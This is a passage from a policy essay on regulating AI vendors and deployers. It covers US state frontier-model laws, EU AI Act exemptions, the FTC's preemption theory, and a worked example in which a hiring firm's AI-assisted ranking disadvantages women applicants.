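Three states have gone further and regulated the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois' law takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

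California can also penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about which safeguards the company's framework required. The state's attorney general can now take such a dispute to court, where a judge could reject the company's interpretation.

These laws mainly address disasters, though. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also covers only certain causes, such as help with biological weapons or a model that evades human control. Even the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed eight victims and injured about 25 people, falls below the threshold. A recruiter tracking Adler falls far below it, so a vendor could comply fully with the frontier laws without having any rule against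 tracking.

### Where the law runs out

The AI Act exempts any system that serves only military or national security purposes, even if a private contractor runs it. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that this contradicts earlier EU case law and that national security is hard to separate from public security, which includes ordinary policing. If an intelligence service buys a system to watch crowds for terrorists and then lets the city police use it to look for pickpockets, the exemption should no longer apply, because the system no longer serves only national security. But someone outside both agencies would have to find out about the second use.

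The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that a government can be both the customer whose use is in question and the authority that punishes the vendor. Only another public body, such as a court or a legislature, can deal with that conflict. OpenAI accepts this in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), which states that the company "does not perform an oversight role over the government, nor should it".

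In the same announcement, OpenAI offered democratic oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. These bodies may well need the help, since a few officials with paper files can't check a system that makes thousands of recommendations an hour. But an inspector who relies on free OpenAI tools may find it awkward to criticise an OpenAI contract. The company has promised that the oversight bodies will control the evidence and findings, and that the tools will work with other vendors' models "where feasible", but public funding would remove the conflict.

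**Federal and state law.** A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order that told the FTC to explain how state AI laws might conflict with Section 5. The FTC responded in July 2026 with a proposed policy statement on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy". According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the agency would pursue companies that steer a model's outputs towards undisclosed goals, including ideological ones, instead of what users asked for or reasonably expected. Earlier FTC actions on AI mostly concerned exaggerated claims about a product's abilities, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* notes.

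As PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* summarises it, the statement applies the same reasoning to a company that adjusts its model to comply with a state law. Under this reasoning, the company deceives its users if it makes the change without telling them while advertising accuracy, and a state can't require a company to break federal law.

Critics with quite different politics reject the FTC's preemption theory. TechFreedom (2026) writes that Section 5 "by its terms, preempts no state law". The International Center for Law & Economics adds that companies can generally comply with both state AI laws and the FTC Act. The privacy group EPIC (2026) argues that the agency has no authority to override state laws. The critics seem to have the better argument, because the FTC's theory depends on the company not disclosing the adjustment. A company that disclosed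 it could apparently obey both the FTC Act and the state law.

But even a weak theory creates uncertainty. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's AI law in April 2026, and a vendor deciding how to comply with such a law can't know how a court will rule. Colorado has repealed and replaced the original law, as Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes, but the FTC objects to the new one too.

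**Delay and private users.** Public bodies can take a long time, as Ofcom's investigation of the Grok images shows. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office supervises products, such as ChatGPT, that vendors build on their own general-purpose models. If a national authority asks the Office to act against one of these products, it has four months to say whether it will. The AI Act exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. A man who uses a chatbot to follow his former partner may break a stalking law and the vendor's use policy, but he has no duties under the Act.

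### Five jobs, divided

| Job | A vendor can | Only a public body can | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Ban lawful uses of its own product within days | Bind every vendor, including those that object | Technical standards that are workable and compulsory |
| Detecting misuse | Scan prompts and spot patterns across accounts | Force companies to hand over records | Connecting a model's outputs with what happened to people |
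| Judging disputes | Hear its users' appeals | Give outsiders a hearing and a binding ruling | Quick internal appeals that a court can review |
| Punishing | Close accounts and end contracts | Fine, prosecute, or order a product off the market | Cases in which the vendor holds the evidence of a crime |
| Compensating victims | Pay voluntarily | Order payment to someone the company owes nothing by contract | Compulsory insurance or an industry fund |

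A vendor can set stricter limits than a legislature would, but its competitors can ignore them. The amended AI Act offers a useful compromise. If the AI Office investigates a company, the company may propose its own commitments, and the Office can make them binding. The company still writes the rule, using what it knows about its product, but it risks a fine for breaking it. Meta could not have deleted six prohibitions from its global terms so easily if they had been binding commitments.

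Detecting misuse depends on vendors because only they see prompts as they arrive. Most people wouldn't want a government to watch everyone's chats, and doing so would cause more harm than the misuse it found. But a vendor can't search its customers' offices and has little reason to look for evidence against itself. The AI Office can order a company to preserve documents and explain its systems. It can also inspect premises, with a court's permission where national law requires it.

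A vendor's appeals process is open only to its users, and Adler isn't a user in the tracking case. She could go to court, where the judge would have to hear her even if every company in the chain wanted the case dropped.

Closing an account is a mild punishment when a competitor sells a similar model. Public bodies can do more, though their powers vary. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can if the company later breaks an order. The AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to provide information. For a company with $10 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum is about $1.4 million a day.

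None of this compensates victims. Fines that the AI Office collects go into the EU's general budget, so Adler would receive nothing from them. She would need to bring a separate claim under national law, which the amendment leaves intact. A vendor could pay her voluntarily, but its use policy doesn't oblige it to. Lawmakers could also require vendors to insure against such claims or pay into a common fund, as American nuclear operators do for serious accidents.

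### A test: ranking job applicants

Suppose the recruiting firm uses Claude to rank 1,000 applicants, 500 men and 500 women. A qualified person reviews each recommendation, and the firm tells everyone that it used AI. It then interviews 100 of the men but only 60 of the women. Adler is one of the women it rejects.

The firm has followed Anthropic's two conditions on high-risk uses. Anthropic also forbids discriminatory practices, but perhaps nobody noticed any, because each recommendation looked sensible on its own. The pattern shows only in the totals, where 20% of the men and 12% of the women got interviews.

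Anthropic saw the applications but may not know who got an interview. The firm knows who did, but may never have tallied the results. Adler knows only that the firm rejected her. An employment regulator with the power to demand records could compile the figures.

The gap alone wouldn't prove discrimination, because the men might have had more relevant experience. The regulator would need to run the same applications again with only the signs of gender changed. If the change moved 40 women above the cut-off, that would be strong evidence that gender affected the ranking. This test needs the firm's data and the vendor's model, and only the regulator could force both companies to cooperate.

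Anthropic could then decide whether the firm had broken its policy and suspend it, but the firm could move to another vendor the same week. A court could decide whether the firm had discriminated against Adler and order it to pay her. That is a separate question from whether the firm broke Anthropic's policy, and it has a different standard of proof. Ordinary discrimination law already covers the decision, whichever model the firm used. If Adler lives in the EU, data protection law also limits fully automated decisions about her. The AI Act will add a right to an explanation of the system's role in some decisions, but that right depends on whether the system is classed as high-risk, and the EU has postponed the rules that define that class.

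Colorado is an example of how pre-emption could complicate the remedy. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, the FTC believes the state's revised law makes AI companies liable for discriminatory results when customers use their products. If Anthropic found that its model marked women down for career breaks that had no effect on their work, and corrected this, the FTC might treat the correction as an undisclosed ideological adjustment. But the correction would make the model's ranking more accurate, and Anthropic could avoid most of the risk by announcing it.

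The division in the table mostly holds in this test, but it leaves out the deployer. Here that is the recruiting firm, which chose the criteria, made the decisions and holds the most important records. A regulator that supervised only vendors would miss the problem, as would a vendor that relied on its own logs.

### The case against heavier oversight

Companies object most often to the cost of compliance. A ten-person start-up that sells a hiring tool to local shops might need the same documents as a competitor with a thousand lawyers. If the start-up gave up, the largest vendors would gain customers because of a law meant to restrain them. The EU has admitted that compliance cost more than expected, which strengthens the objection. In response, the amended Act gives smaller companies simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines.

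That helps the start-up, but a biased tool does the same harm to a rejected applicant whether a small or a large company made it. Excusing small companies from paperwork is therefore easier to justify than excusing them from a test for bias. Delaying the rules also leaves people who apply for jobs in the meantime without their protection.

Some economists would rely on **competition** instead. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that market forces discipline companies whose models repeatedly give false or unreliable answers. This is plausible when the mistake harms the customer, as it does when a model invents a precedent for a lawyer. Competition works badly for hiring, because the recruiting firm chooses the tool but its mistakes harm Adler, and the firm may never learn that it rejected the best candidate.

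Regulators also make mistakes. The FTC restricted Rytr for about a year, then concluded that its own complaint hadn't described a violation. A vendor could have withdrawn a bad rule in an afternoon. But the FTC based its reversal on a new president's policy as well as a legal argument, so the reversal might itself be the mistake.

A fair procedure is the best protection against such errors. Before the AI Office finds a violation, it must show the company its preliminary findings, and the company can see much of the file. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel or change any fine. A person whose account a vendor closes by mistake usually gets far less procedural protection.

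**Capture**, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises, is a more worrying possibility. AI regulators are especially vulnerable because the vendors employ most of the experts and hold most of the data. The AI Office can appoint independent outside experts, and it must publish its decisions with the names of the companies, which makes favouritism easier to spot. Giving public-interest groups a right to challenge weak decisions, as Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, would also help. The risk that a captured regulator might side with companies too often is a poor argument for self-governance, which leaves companies to regulate themselves.

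**Political abuse** is the hardest objection to answer. EFF (2026) argues that the FTC's proposed statement would make the agency the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that the statement's vagueness invites officials to put informal pressure on developers. For example, while the FTC is investigating a vendor, an official might phone to complain that the vendor's chatbot gives "inaccurate" answers about the president's record. The vendor might change the answers to protect itself, and because the official issued no order, a court might have nothing to review.

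Abandoning AI regulation wouldn't remove this danger. The Trump administration used its powers over government purchasing to punish Anthropic, which had to go to the courts for protection. The administration would have had those powers without any AI law. But the objection does affect what powers a regulator should have. If the law forbids hiring tools from ranking otherwise identical applications differently because of gender, an official has to produce test results, and the company can run the same test to refute them. A law that just demands "accurate" AI gives the official far more room to punish answers the government dislikes.
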